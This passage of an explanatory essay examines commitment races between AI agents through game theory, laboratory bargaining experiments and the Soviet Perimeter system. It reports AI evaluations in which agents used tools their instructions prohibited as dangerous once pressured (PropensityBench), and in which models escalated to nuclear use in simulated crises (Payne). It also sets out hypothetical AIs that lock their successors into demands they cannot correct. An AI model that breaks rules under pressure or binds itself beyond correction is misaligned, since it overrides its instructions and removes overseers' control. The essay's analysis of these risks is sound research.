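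In the report's example, Rita and Robert disagree about which restaurant to visit or whom to hire. If Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has fewer options left. He may gradually trust Rita less, without either of them realising that the assistant is the cause. This hardly matters if they are friends choosing a restaurant, but it could matter a lot if they are elected representatives dividing public money between schools and social care. Robert can limit the damage by no longer using his assistant and talking to Rita directly. The report also notes that early commitment can benefit others, for example when a firm brings a useful product to market sooner.

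The timing game suggests where such a race would stop. Suppose assistants meet at random and users switch to whichever kind earns more. If committing assistants demand 60, they earn more than waiting ones until they make up 20% of the total, and less beyond that. If they demand 80, their share would grow to 60%, and the average payoff would fall from 50 to 32, even though each user switched to the kind that was earning more at the time.

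### What economists found about moving early

In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg pointed out that a firm often does better as a leader than as a follower, and economists have asked who moves first ever since. In the usual setting, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If one firm commits to a large output, its rival must produce less or the price will collapse.

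*Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, working paper 1988, published 1990) let the firms choose when to move. Each either commits to a quantity in the first period, without knowing what the other is doing, or waits until the second period and sees whether the other has committed. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, used this game in the laboratory. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. If the only choices are to commit to the leader's best quantity, 12, or to wait, the profits are:

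| | B commits to 12 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 12** | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| **A waits** | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

The structure is the same as in the game over 100 units. Hamilton and Slutsky found that one firm should lead and the other should wait, but their theory didn't determine which. In another equilibrium, both firms commit early to a moderate 8 units each, but a firm never does worse by waiting than by committing to 8, and sometimes does better. A fair demand in the game over 100 units has the same weakness. An agent that commits to 50 gets nothing if the other has committed to 60, but gets 40 if it waits. So hurrying to commit to a fair share doesn't protect an agent when neither side can see the other's commitment in time.

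#### Who should lead

Differences between the firms can settle who leads. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) shows that the firm with lower costs should commit, because committing is less risky for it. Suppose A's costs in this market are 10 per unit and B's are 6, and each can commit to its own best leading quantity or wait. Compared with waiting, committing raises B's profit by 10.9 and A's by 3.6 if the rival waits, but lowers B's by 36 and A's by 25 if the rival also commits. B should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that A will commit is below 23%, while A needs the chance that B will commit to be below 12%. If neither knows what the other will do, B is more willing to take the risk, and A waits because both can work this out.

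Agents may not always have to race to commit, since two agents with a known difference in strength may both see which of them will lead. But they have to know each other's costs, and agents in a commitment race may bind themselves before they learn them. Two copies of the same AI system would have no such difference to rely on.

Uncertainty can also give an agent reason to wait. Van Damme and Hurkens note that a firm has more reason to wait if it is unsure what quantity its rival might commit to, because by waiting it can respond to the actual choice. They also describe earlier models in which firms don't learn how strong demand will be until the second period. In these models, both firms can be expected to wait if this uncertainty is large, and to move early if there is none.

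The rush to commit seems to get worse with more participants. Huck and colleagues cite a theoretical result that in markets with more than two firms, all firms, or all but one, commit in the first period.

#### How people behaved

In the main version of the experiment by Huck and colleagues, 30 students played about 30 rounds with changing partners and could choose any whole quantity from 3 to 15. They committed early in 61% of cases, compared with 40% in the theoretical equilibrium for identical firms. In that equilibrium, a firm that commits early chooses 10 units, and each firm expects a profit of 58, less than the 64 it would earn if both waited.

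But few of the students who committed tried to take full advantage. Only 9.8% of early commitments were to 12 units, and more than a quarter were to the moderate quantity of 8. Commitments to 6 or 7 units, which leave room for both firms to profit, rose from 9.9% in the first half of the experiment to 24.4% in the second.

The students who waited gave those who moved first good reason for restraint, because they punished greedy leaders. If a leader produces 12 units, a follower who only wants profit should produce 6. The trend that Huck and colleagues estimated from followers' behaviour implies nearly 9, which would have cut the leader's profit from 72 to about 38, well below the 64 it could have had if both had waited. Followers gave up some of their own profit to punish leaders, although they seldom met the same partner again soon. People in this experiment did hurry, but followers did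 not yield to leaders as readily as step 1 of Kokotajlo's argument requires.

Hamilton and Slutsky proposed another version in which firms first bind themselves to a production period and choose their quantities later. In theory, both firms should choose the earlier period. When *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* tested this, a substantial proportion of participants chose the later period, so people don't always hurry when the theory predicts they will.

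### When the other side can't see clearly

All of this assumes that a follower sees exactly what the leader did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in observation eliminate the first-mover advantage. If he is right, agents whose actions are hard to observe accurately have little to gain by committing early.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game that shows the reasoning. The leader chooses S, which is firm, or C, which is accommodating, and the follower responds with S or C. The leader's payoff comes first:

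| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader plays S and gets 4.80 instead of the 3.20 it would get from C.

Suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will dismiss a report of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6.40, so certainty that the leader plays S can't be part of an equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader plays C, it will ignore reports of S, and the leader can do no better than C. As long as neither player randomises, this is the only equilibrium, and the leader gets 3.20, the same as if it had no chance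 to move first.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. The game above has another equilibrium, in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. A report of C is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower takes it seriously and responds by playing C about half the time. This is just enough to deter the leader from switching, and the leader expects a payoff of about 4.78, almost the full advantage.

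Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, apart from special cases, at least one of the outcomes predicted for perfect observation still approximately holds when observation has small errors. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that contests in which the second mover can pay to observe the first mover's action more precisely also have an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

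Huck and Müller's results also count against Bagwell. They had 20 leaders play five rounds at each level of error, each time with a new partner. With 1% errors, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% errors, only 7 played S in the first round, but 14 did in the last. So people hesitated when observation was visibly unreliable, but experience largely overcame this. The number playing S in the last round was no higher with perfect observation, apparently because some players got bored and tried something else.

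Imperfect inspection probably won't prevent a race between AI agents. A published program or smart contract lets the other side see the commitment almost perfectly. But test runs of a neural network may be wrong far more than 10% of the time on the rare inputs that matter, and none of these experiments covers errors that large.

### Deadlines are a different kind of hurry

In a commitment race, the agents themselves create the hurry, because each wants to act before it has to adapt to the other. A deadline, by contrast, comes from outside and applies to both sides equally. The two are easy to confuse, and nearly all the evidence on AI agents in a hurry is about deadlines.

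Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both acted at the same time, and could choose anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 12 of the games, the scenario set a turn by which the crisis would be decided. The other nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. Leaving out games that a model played against itself, the results were:

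| | Open-ended, won–lost | Deadline, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 also became far more aggressive under a deadline. On Payne's scale, 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 a full nuclear exchange. The median of GPT-5.2's highest level in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median stayed around 850 with or without a deadline.

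In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one, and here it turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Just before this, Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats.

These results don't show that a lack of time made the models think badly. The deadline limited the number of turns, but the models followed the same reasoning steps on each turn. The deadline did change the stakes, because a side that was losing near the end had no later turn in which to recover. A desperate gamble can make sense in that position. GPT-5.2 won more often by taking risks, so its restraint was, if anything, the worse strategy for winning.

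The sample is also very small, with GPT-5.2's 0% based on four games and its 75% on eight. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a regime's fight for survival, so Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the story. He still thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios suggests that the deadlines had an effect.

Payne's simulation also bears on whether AI agents would yield to a rival's commitment. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. The threats weren't binding, so a model could reasonably doubt them. But if agents responded to binding commitments in the same way, committing first would bring little advantage, and it would do a great deal of damage when both sides committed.

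#### Pressure and forbidden shortcuts

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes AI agents break rules. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and one that the instructions clearly prohibited as dangerous. The safe tool always returned an error the agent could not fix. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure versions, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, and the predicted harm from delay grew. Other versions used pressures such as financial losses or the threat of replacing the agent.

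At the highest level of pressure, the models had used the prohibited tool in 46.9% of cases on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so in 79%. OpenAI's o3 had one of the lowest rates without pressure, about 2%, and the lowest under pressure. When asked, the models agreed more than 99% of the time that the prohibited tools were unsafe. All six kinds of pressure had an effect, but the 46.9% average combines them, so it doesn't measure the effect of deadlines alone.

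Pressure may not explain all of the increase. Each new message gave the agent up to 12 more turns to try the forbidden tool, after the safe one had failed more times. An agent with a small chance of breaking the rules each turn would eventually break them even if the messages were friendly. The deadlines existed only in the messages, so these models had no less time to think either. The experiment suggests that agents under pressure take shortcuts they know to be wrong. An agent that feared losing a commitment race might skip its checks in the same way, but these scenarios did not include a race.

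### People under time pressure

Experimenters can directly limit how long people have to think, and the results are mixed. In bargaining experiments published in 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that many agreements come in the last moments before a deadline. This is nearly the opposite of a commitment race, because the bargainers hold out as long as they can, hoping the other side will concede.

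In most studies, shorter deadlines have made bargainers concede more, but in others they have made agreement less likely. In an experiment by Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003), one person proposed how to split a sum and the other could accept, or reject it and leave both with nothing. People under time pressure rejected about 60% of proposals, compared with 20% for those with plenty of time. The difference disappeared when participants played repeatedly with new partners. So haste can lead inexperienced people to reject deals they would otherwise accept, though this effect seems to go away with some practice.

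Whether time pressure makes people more cooperative is even less clear. *Follow the heart or the head?* recounts a 2012 experiment by Rand and colleagues in which people who had to decide quickly how much to contribute to a public good gave more than those who had to wait. This suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) found the effect when they described the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative description.

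In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the 2012 experiment together and found practically no difference overall. An effect appeared only when they left out people who had missed the time limits, and those people may differ from the rest in other ways. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that none of the 12 earlier tests by independent groups had found that time pressure increases cooperation. It also reports a new experiment, intended to make more people keep to the limits, in which time pressure did increase cooperation.

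The effect of time pressure may depend on how strong it is. Experiments usually gave people ten seconds to decide, after letting them read the instructions for as long as they liked. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) also limited the time for reading the instructions, so people had hardly any chance to think beforehand. They cooperated less in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

All of this is hard to apply to AI agents. People in a hurry fall back on habits from daily life, whereas a language model with a small reasoning budget gives whatever response its training has made most likely. A model can also produce pages of reasoning in the ten seconds that count as time pressure for a human.

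### No direct test so far

No published experiment seems to have tested a commitment race between AI agents directly. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studies a different sense of commitment, in which a single language-model agent settles on one interpretation of a task early and sticks to it. The paper detects this by comparing the model's internal states across repeated runs. An agent with this habit might choose bad commitments even without a rival to hurry it.

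A direct test would let two agents choose when to bind themselves, enforce their commitments, and give them something useful to learn by waiting. It could start from the game over 100 units. If agents committed earlier when they expected a rival could commit too, and chose worse commitments as a result, that would be the first direct support for Kokotajlo's argument. The agents might instead wait and split the 100 units equally, as language models often do when they bargain.

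## How do commitments become incompatible, and what does a clash cost?

Commitments are incompatible when they can't all be carried out, for example when two agents each commit to taking 60% of the same resource. In the timing game, agents make incompatible commitments because each gambles on being the only one to commit. Agents can also clash because they learn of each other's commitments too late, or because each sincerely considers its own demand fair. The harm from a clash depends largely on how long the commitments last.

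### Committing before the other side can check

Suppose two AIs are each about to hand over to a successor, and each can lock its successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. The lock takes effect at once, but the other AI needs time to verify it. Either AI would settle for 40% if it verified the other's lock before locking in its own successor. If both lock their successors before either has finished checking, the successors are locked into demands that add up to 120%.

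How often this happens depends on how long verification takes. If each AI commits at a random moment in the same 100 days, their commitments cross 19% of the time when verification takes ten days and 2% of the time when it takes one day.

Faster verification would help a lot if agents committed at random moments, but in a race both try to commit as early as possible. Two copies of the same system that start together might commit within the same second, and then even a check that takes a minute is too slow. If an agent commits by locking in a successor, the successor will discover the clash but won't be able to resolve it by changing its demand.

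### Two standards of fairness

An agent might try to stay out of the race by committing only to resist unfair treatment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes how this could go wrong. Two AIs think about game theory for a little while, and each then alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

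Both solutions are formulas for a fair deal, and both depend only on how much each agent gains compared with having no deal. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses each agent's maximum gain, which is the most it could gain from a deal that doesn't leave the other worse off than with no deal. It gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains, and that fraction is as large as possible.

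If two agents divide 100 units and value every unit equally, both formulas give 50 each. But suppose they are sharing 100 hours on a computer, and B has only 50 hours of work to run while A could use all 100:

| | A's hours | B's hours | Product | A's share of its maximum | B's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 100% |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 67% | 67% |

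You can make a reasonable case for either. B can argue that its 50-hour limit shouldn't change the answer, because it only rules out deals that nobody would have called fair anyway. A can reply that an equal split gives B everything it could want, but gives A only half of what A could want. Neither is making a mathematical mistake, so further thought might not lead them to agree.

If A has bound itself to accept no less than 67 hours and B no less than 50, their demands total 117 and they can't make a deal. In Kokotajlo's example they have also promised to punish each other, so they lose more than the computer time. He worries that an AI with good values could get into so many such fights that its makers would wish they had built one that cared only about making paperclips.

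In this example, different standards lead to a clash only if each agent holds the one that favours it. If A believed in the Nash solution and B in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would ask for 50 and 33 hours, leaving 17 unclaimed. If each had picked one of the two standards at random before knowing what they would bargain over, they would clash in a quarter of cases like this one. If both waited to see which standard suited them and then committed without talking, they would clash every time. So an agent that waits to learn more doesn't necessarily make a safer commitment.

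### Risking a clash on purpose

Would two rational bargainers who understand all this still make incompatible demands? Schelling thought they might, and in 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a formal model in which they do. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, presents a simpler version of it:

1. A and B each demand part of 100 units, at the same moment.
2. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over.
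3. If they add up to more, each agent privately learns what backing down would cost it. With probability *q* the cost is prohibitive, and otherwise it is zero.
4. Each agent then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both back down, they split the difference. If both stick, they get nothing.

A demand in this model is only an attempt at commitment, because the agent doesn't yet know whether it will be able to back down. Suppose *q* is 20%. In one equilibrium, both agents demand 60 units. In 64% of cases both back down and get 50 each. In 32% only one can back down, and it gets 40 while the other gets 60. In 4% neither can back down, and they get nothing. Each agent gets 48 units on average, as in the timing game with the same demand.

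Neither agent can do better by changing its demand. If A asked for 50 while B still asked for 60, A would expect about 43. If A asked for more than 60, B would do better to hold firm even when backing down was free, and A would expect only 32.

Demanding 50 each is not an equilibrium, because if B demands 50, A can expect nearly 53 by demanding 60. The chance that A is stuck with its demand while B is free to give in is 16%, four times the chance that both are stuck. Dutta proves that if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of a clash. In Crawford's original model, too, bargainers can usually find a safe equilibrium when commitments are likely to hold but, surprisingly, can't avoid the risk when commitments are unreliable enough.

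According to Dutta, a model that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published in 2008 is even more pessimistic. Both agents try to commit to the highest demand possible, so there is always some risk of a clash. In this model, a commitment device binds an agent with a fixed probability and otherwise makes it back down. An agent can also choose to wait. Suppose that each device works half the time and that the agents split the 100 units equally if neither is bound. Their expected payoffs from demanding everything or waiting are:

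| | B demands everything | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands everything** | 37.5, 37.5 | 75, 25 |
| **A waits** | 25, 75 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agents demand everything, and they clash a quarter of the time. If the devices worked 90% of the time, the agents would clash in 81% of cases and each expect 9.5 units. So in this model, more reliable devices leave both agents worse off.

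Greed makes the problem worse, as in the timing game. If A demands everything and its device works, B gets nothing whether or not it waits.

#### Which assumptions matter

These results depend on what it costs to back down and on who knows the cost. In the models above, backing down is either free or impossible. Dutta also considers costs anywhere in between, which both agents learn almost exactly before deciding whether to keep their commitments. If both agents face the same cost, they never clash in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, they don't clash as long as high costs are likely enough.

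The difference comes from how an agent's demand affects its opponent. If A asks for 90 instead of 60, B would get only 10 by backing down, so a fairly small cost is enough to make B hold out. Greedy demands therefore fail more often, so both agents ask for less. When B's cost is prohibitive, B holds out whatever A demands, so asking for less makes no difference.

If both sides know the costs from the beginning and can choose whether to incur them, the outcome is usually efficient. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) attributes this result to models by Abhinay Muthoo and others. Commitments then affect how much each side gets without reducing the total.

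Dutta questions the 2008 model because it is hard to think of a device that would force a bargainer to give in whatever the other side does. If A's device fails and A learns that B's has failed too, A would rather stand firm and let B concede. The objection seems fair, although two agents that can both see that neither is bound might just start again.

For AI agents, the danger of a clash probably depends on the commitment device. Two agents that have both published the size of the deposit they would lose by backing down are close to the harmless case. An unalterable program makes backing down impossible, and an agent that installs one without being sure it will work as intended is much closer to the cases where clashes occur.

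### Stubborn opponents and long standoffs

Agents can also lose a lot without any binding commitment, if each thinks the other might be bound. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining in which each side has some chance of being stubborn, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer has a reason to imitate a stubborn one, because once it shows that it is flexible, it has to give in. The two then wait for each other to concede.

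*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes on this model, gives formulas for how long the agents wait. Suppose A and B each demand 60 of 100 units, each day of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 1%, and each agent has a 5% chance of being stubborn. An ordinary agent can get 40 units by giving in, so it loses 0.4 units by waiting another day. If the other side gives in that day, the ordinary agent gains 20 units. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss if each side has a 2% chance of giving in per day.

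On average, a deal then takes about 25 days. If neither has conceded after 150 days, each can be sure that the other is stubborn, and they never agree. This happens only when both are stubborn, which is 0.25% of the time. Yet an ordinary agent expects only 40 units, the same as if it had given in on the first day. The delay destroys about a fifth of the total value, far more than permanent clashes do.

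More hopefully, Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as stubborn bargainers become very rare, provided there are many possible demands to imitate. The agent with the more moderate demand is in the stronger position, so a greedy one has to give in almost at once, and two equally patient agents end up splitting equally. But stubborn AI agents may not be rare, because creating one only takes writing a program with a fixed demand or telling a delegate never to accept less.

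### More than two parties

Three agents' commitments can clash even when every pair is compatible. If each agent has committed to taking 40 of 100 units, any two demands total 80, but all three total 120.

Whether clashing commitments waste part of the gains depends largely on whether everyone has to agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal below a certain amount, and each declaration is binding with a fixed probability. Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the gains. Equilibria without waste exist only if there are few enough players and their commitments are likely enough to hold. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A majority can leave out a player who demands too much, so a greedy commitment may earn that player nothing.

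### How people behave in the laboratory

People seem to clash less than more pessimistic models predict, at least when there is an obvious fair deal. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 people bargain over 12 euros. A responder set the lowest share they would accept, and then a proposer offered a split. If the offer was too low, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could publicly commit to a minimum before the offer. In another, both could commit at the same time, without knowing what the other would do. Nobody could take a commitment back. Each person played 16 rounds, each with a new partner.

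A selfish responder should commit to 10 euros, because the proposer can't get more than 2 by refusing, but responders committed to about 6.4 euros on average. When both sides could commit, some pairs clashed in the early rounds. By the end, nearly all commitments were to 5 or 6 euros, and the players wasted almost nothing. Agreement was by then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the game without public commitments, although theory predicted no difference.

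The players could easily have disagreed about what was fair. An equal split of the money is 6 euros each. But the proposer gets 2 euros without a deal, so an equal split of the gains from agreement would give the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If proposers had insisted on 7 and responders on 6, they would have clashed every time. Instead they settled on equal amounts of money, a convention most people know. AI agents from different developers may not share such a convention when they bargain over something harder to divide.

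People are also less willing to bind themselves than the theory suggests they should be. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, responders chose both a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

The evidence on stubborn opponents is less encouraging. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model by including obstinate bargainers in a laboratory experiment. Other participants imitated them, as the model predicts, but aggressive demands were more common and conflicts lasted longer than it predicts.

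People who play sixteen rounds for small stakes can also learn from their clashes. An AI that locks in its successor's demands may get only one try, so the early rounds are probably a better guide to its behavior than the late ones.

### Why duration matters

A clash does much less harm if one of the commitments soon expires. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who first commit to incompatible offers and then reach agreement once one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

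How much the agents lose depends heavily on how long their commitments last. Suppose again that a deal loses 1% of its value per day. If each of two incompatible commitments has a 5% chance of lapsing on any day, then on average one lapses after about ten days and the agents lose around 9% of the deal's value. If the chance is 0.1% per day, they wait around 500 days and lose 83%. If the commitments never lapse, the agents lose everything.

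Duration also matters for commitments that are unwise in themselves, such as the contract that required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. That contract would be a mistake even if nobody else had committed to anything, and an agent can avoid such mistakes by thinking more carefully. A demand for 60%, by contrast, is harmful only in combination with another demand. If the other side had made no demand, the agents would have split the resource 60–40 and wasted nothing. Careful thought won't prevent a clash if the agent has no way of knowing what others have bound themselves to.

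Both problems grow with time. Suppose a commitment has a 2% chance each year of meeting a situation that its maker didn't foresee and in which carrying it out would be disastrous. Over 50 years, the chance of meeting at least one such situation is 64%. A long-lasting commitment will also meet more commitments by others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 2% chance of having incompatible commitments, the chance of at least one clash is about 60%.

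An agent that can still change its mind might notice the problem in time. But if it has bound its successors, they have to carry out its instructions even if they understand the situation far better than it did, because the firmness that makes the commitment credible also prevents them from correcting it.

#### Rigid rules and small errors

Even a commitment to cooperate can fail this way. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each has bound itself to "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until the other defects once and then defecting forever. This strongly deters defection as long as both agents see each other's moves correctly. But if each round has a 1% chance that one of them mistakes cooperation for defection, their cooperation lasts only about 100 rounds on average. After that they get 1 point per round instead of 2, although neither tried to exploit the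 other.

Errors can also spread from one commitment to the next. Suppose ten companies in a supply chain have agents that have all promised to immediately stop trading with any partner that misses a delivery. Each promise seems reasonable, since it discourages carelessness. But when one company misses a delivery, the next can't make its own, and so on through the chain. If each company has a 1% chance per month of missing a delivery by accident, the whole chain stops in nearly 10% of months. A human manager would probably ask the supplier what happened before deciding whether to stop trading.

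#### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee that it would retaliate against a nuclear attack even if the attack killed its leaders. The system, Perimeter, entered service in the mid-1980s, and many people know it as the Dead Hand. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but the usual description is roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
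2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checked whether its communication links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it found explosions and the links were dead, a small crew in a protected bunker received the authority to launch.
5. If the crew gave the order, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch commands to the remaining missiles.

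The designers also considered a version without a crew, in which the machine would make the final decision. By most accounts, the Soviet leadership rejected it.

People who worked on Perimeter have argued that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to strike back has to decide whether to launch within minutes of a warning. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was real. This is a serious argument, because false warnings did occur. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Perimeter's sensors wouldn't have reacted to this error, because they detected explosions, not approaching missiles.

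The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, however, and the American public learned of it only in the 1990s. A country can't be deterred by a commitment it doesn't know about, so while Perimeter was secret it couldn't discourage an attack, though it could still give Soviet leaders more time.

Its conditions were also only a rough sign of what its builders cared about. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, but not who caused it or why. An accident with a Soviet warhead during a breakdown in communications could have looked much like an American attack. The crew might have recognised such a mistake, while a fully automatic version would have had nobody to catch it. But the crew, in a sealed bunker with dead phone lines, may not have had much more information than the machine.

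If the United States had built a similar system, a mistaken Soviet launch could have triggered it. Its sensors would have detected real explosions, and it would have retaliated as designed.

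## Would rational agents avoid the race to commit?

Committing first helps an agent only if the other side gives in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who also works on theories of rational choice, thinks sensible agents wouldn't give in. In a reply to Kokotajlo's post, he wrote that commitment races happen only between agents who in some sense "act like idiots" when an opponent seems committed. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, but several other researchers did not.

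### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky's example is a game over $10. A demands a share, and B either accepts and keeps the rest, or refuses and neither gets anything. B thinks $5 each is fair. If A demands $6, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would do better asking for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help A, because B's probability of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

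By the same rule, B accepts any demand for more than $5 with a probability just under 5/*d*, where *d* is the demand in dollars. A demand for $9 succeeds about 56% of the time, so A again expects just under $5. B refuses just often enough to make greed unprofitable, so even a greedy opponent usually gets a deal. Yudkowsky stresses that he isn't at war with agents that ask for $6. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, by contrast, bind themselves to punish each other heavily.

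B loses money under this policy whenever someone demands $6 anyway, averaging $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting. But some agents that would have demanded $6 will ask for $5 instead, and B gains $1 each time. B comes out ahead if the policy deters more than 40% of the agents that would otherwise demand $6. For demands of $9, the threshold is only 10%, because B loses just $1 by refusing and gains $4 whenever the policy works. But if a refusal also cost B $100, because A had threatened to destroy something, the policy would have to deter about 95% of those who would otherwise demand $6.

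If every agent that waits follows this rule, it ends the race in the timing game over 100 units. An agent that waits now accepts a demand for 60 just under five sixths of the time:

| | B commits to 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 60** | 0, 0 | just under 50, 33 |
| **A waits** | 33, just under 50 | 50, 50 |

Waiting is better whatever the other agent does, so neither has a reason to hurry.

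If some agents always give in, the others must refuse more often to keep a demand for 60 from being worthwhile against agents that wait. If half always give in, the other half must refuse a third of the time. If more than five sixths always give in, the demand is worthwhile even when all the others refuse every time. So a few agents with good principles can't stop a race if nearly everyone else gives in.

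### Is it rational to refuse?

Once A's demand is fixed, B gets $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it seems odd to call refusing rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You share an island with someone who has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to make you work as a slave. If you could visibly become someone who ignores threats, it would be rational to do so, because the threats would probably stop. But suppose the other person forgets that you have changed and threatens you once more, over a coconut. You refuse, and the bomb kills you both. Parfit concluded that this refusal is irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who refuses.

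Yudkowsky doesn't accept this split. He thinks a rational agent follows the policy that does best overall, taking into account how the policy affects others who predict what the agent will do. He developed his first theory of this kind because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. He suggests being similarly suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9.

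DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fails. Agents in that dilemma can agree on an outcome they both want and only need a way to reach it, whereas agents who are bargaining want different outcomes, and being more capable may not help them agree. This seems right, and the prisoner's dilemma can also turn into a bargaining problem once agents can commit, as in the earlier example of the offer to cooperate with probability 0.51.

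### When both sides ask for what they think is fair

Yudkowsky's rule works smoothly if both agents think $5 is fair. Suppose instead that each sincerely believes it deserves $6. A demands $6, but B thinks A deserves only $4, so B accepts with a probability just under 4/6. On average, A gets almost $4 and B gets about $2.67. They both get nothing about a third of the time, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

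The loss grows quickly with the disagreement:

| Each thinks its own fair share is | Chance of a deal | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **$6** | 67% | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| **$7** | 43% | $3.00 | $1.29 |
| **$8** | 25% | $2.00 | $0.50 |

This is still much better than two unbreakable demands for $6, which would always leave both agents with nothing. But A has almost no reason to lower its demand. Asking for $4, which B would certainly accept, would gain A only a tiny amount, because B already accepts the $6 demand at a rate just below 4/6. B could give A a stronger reason by refusing more often, but that would also cost B more.

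Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for such agents to compromise. Each starts from the split it considers fair, then makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent than the one before. Suppose each step costs the agent making the offer $1 and the other agent 10 cents. A first proposes $6 for itself and $4 for B, then $5 and $3.90, then $4 and $3.80. B makes the same offers with the roles swapped. Their offers meet at about $3.78 each, and $2.44 is wasted. If A exaggerated its fair share and started from $7 instead, it would end up with only $3.67.

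An agent still has to agree to use this procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that is confident its opponent will back down. If the AI agrees, the opponent knows that a disagreement will no longer do much harm and may demand more, so the AI refuses. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but that is hard to check because it depends on what the opponent would have demanded if the AI had refused.

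### Will AI systems reason this way?

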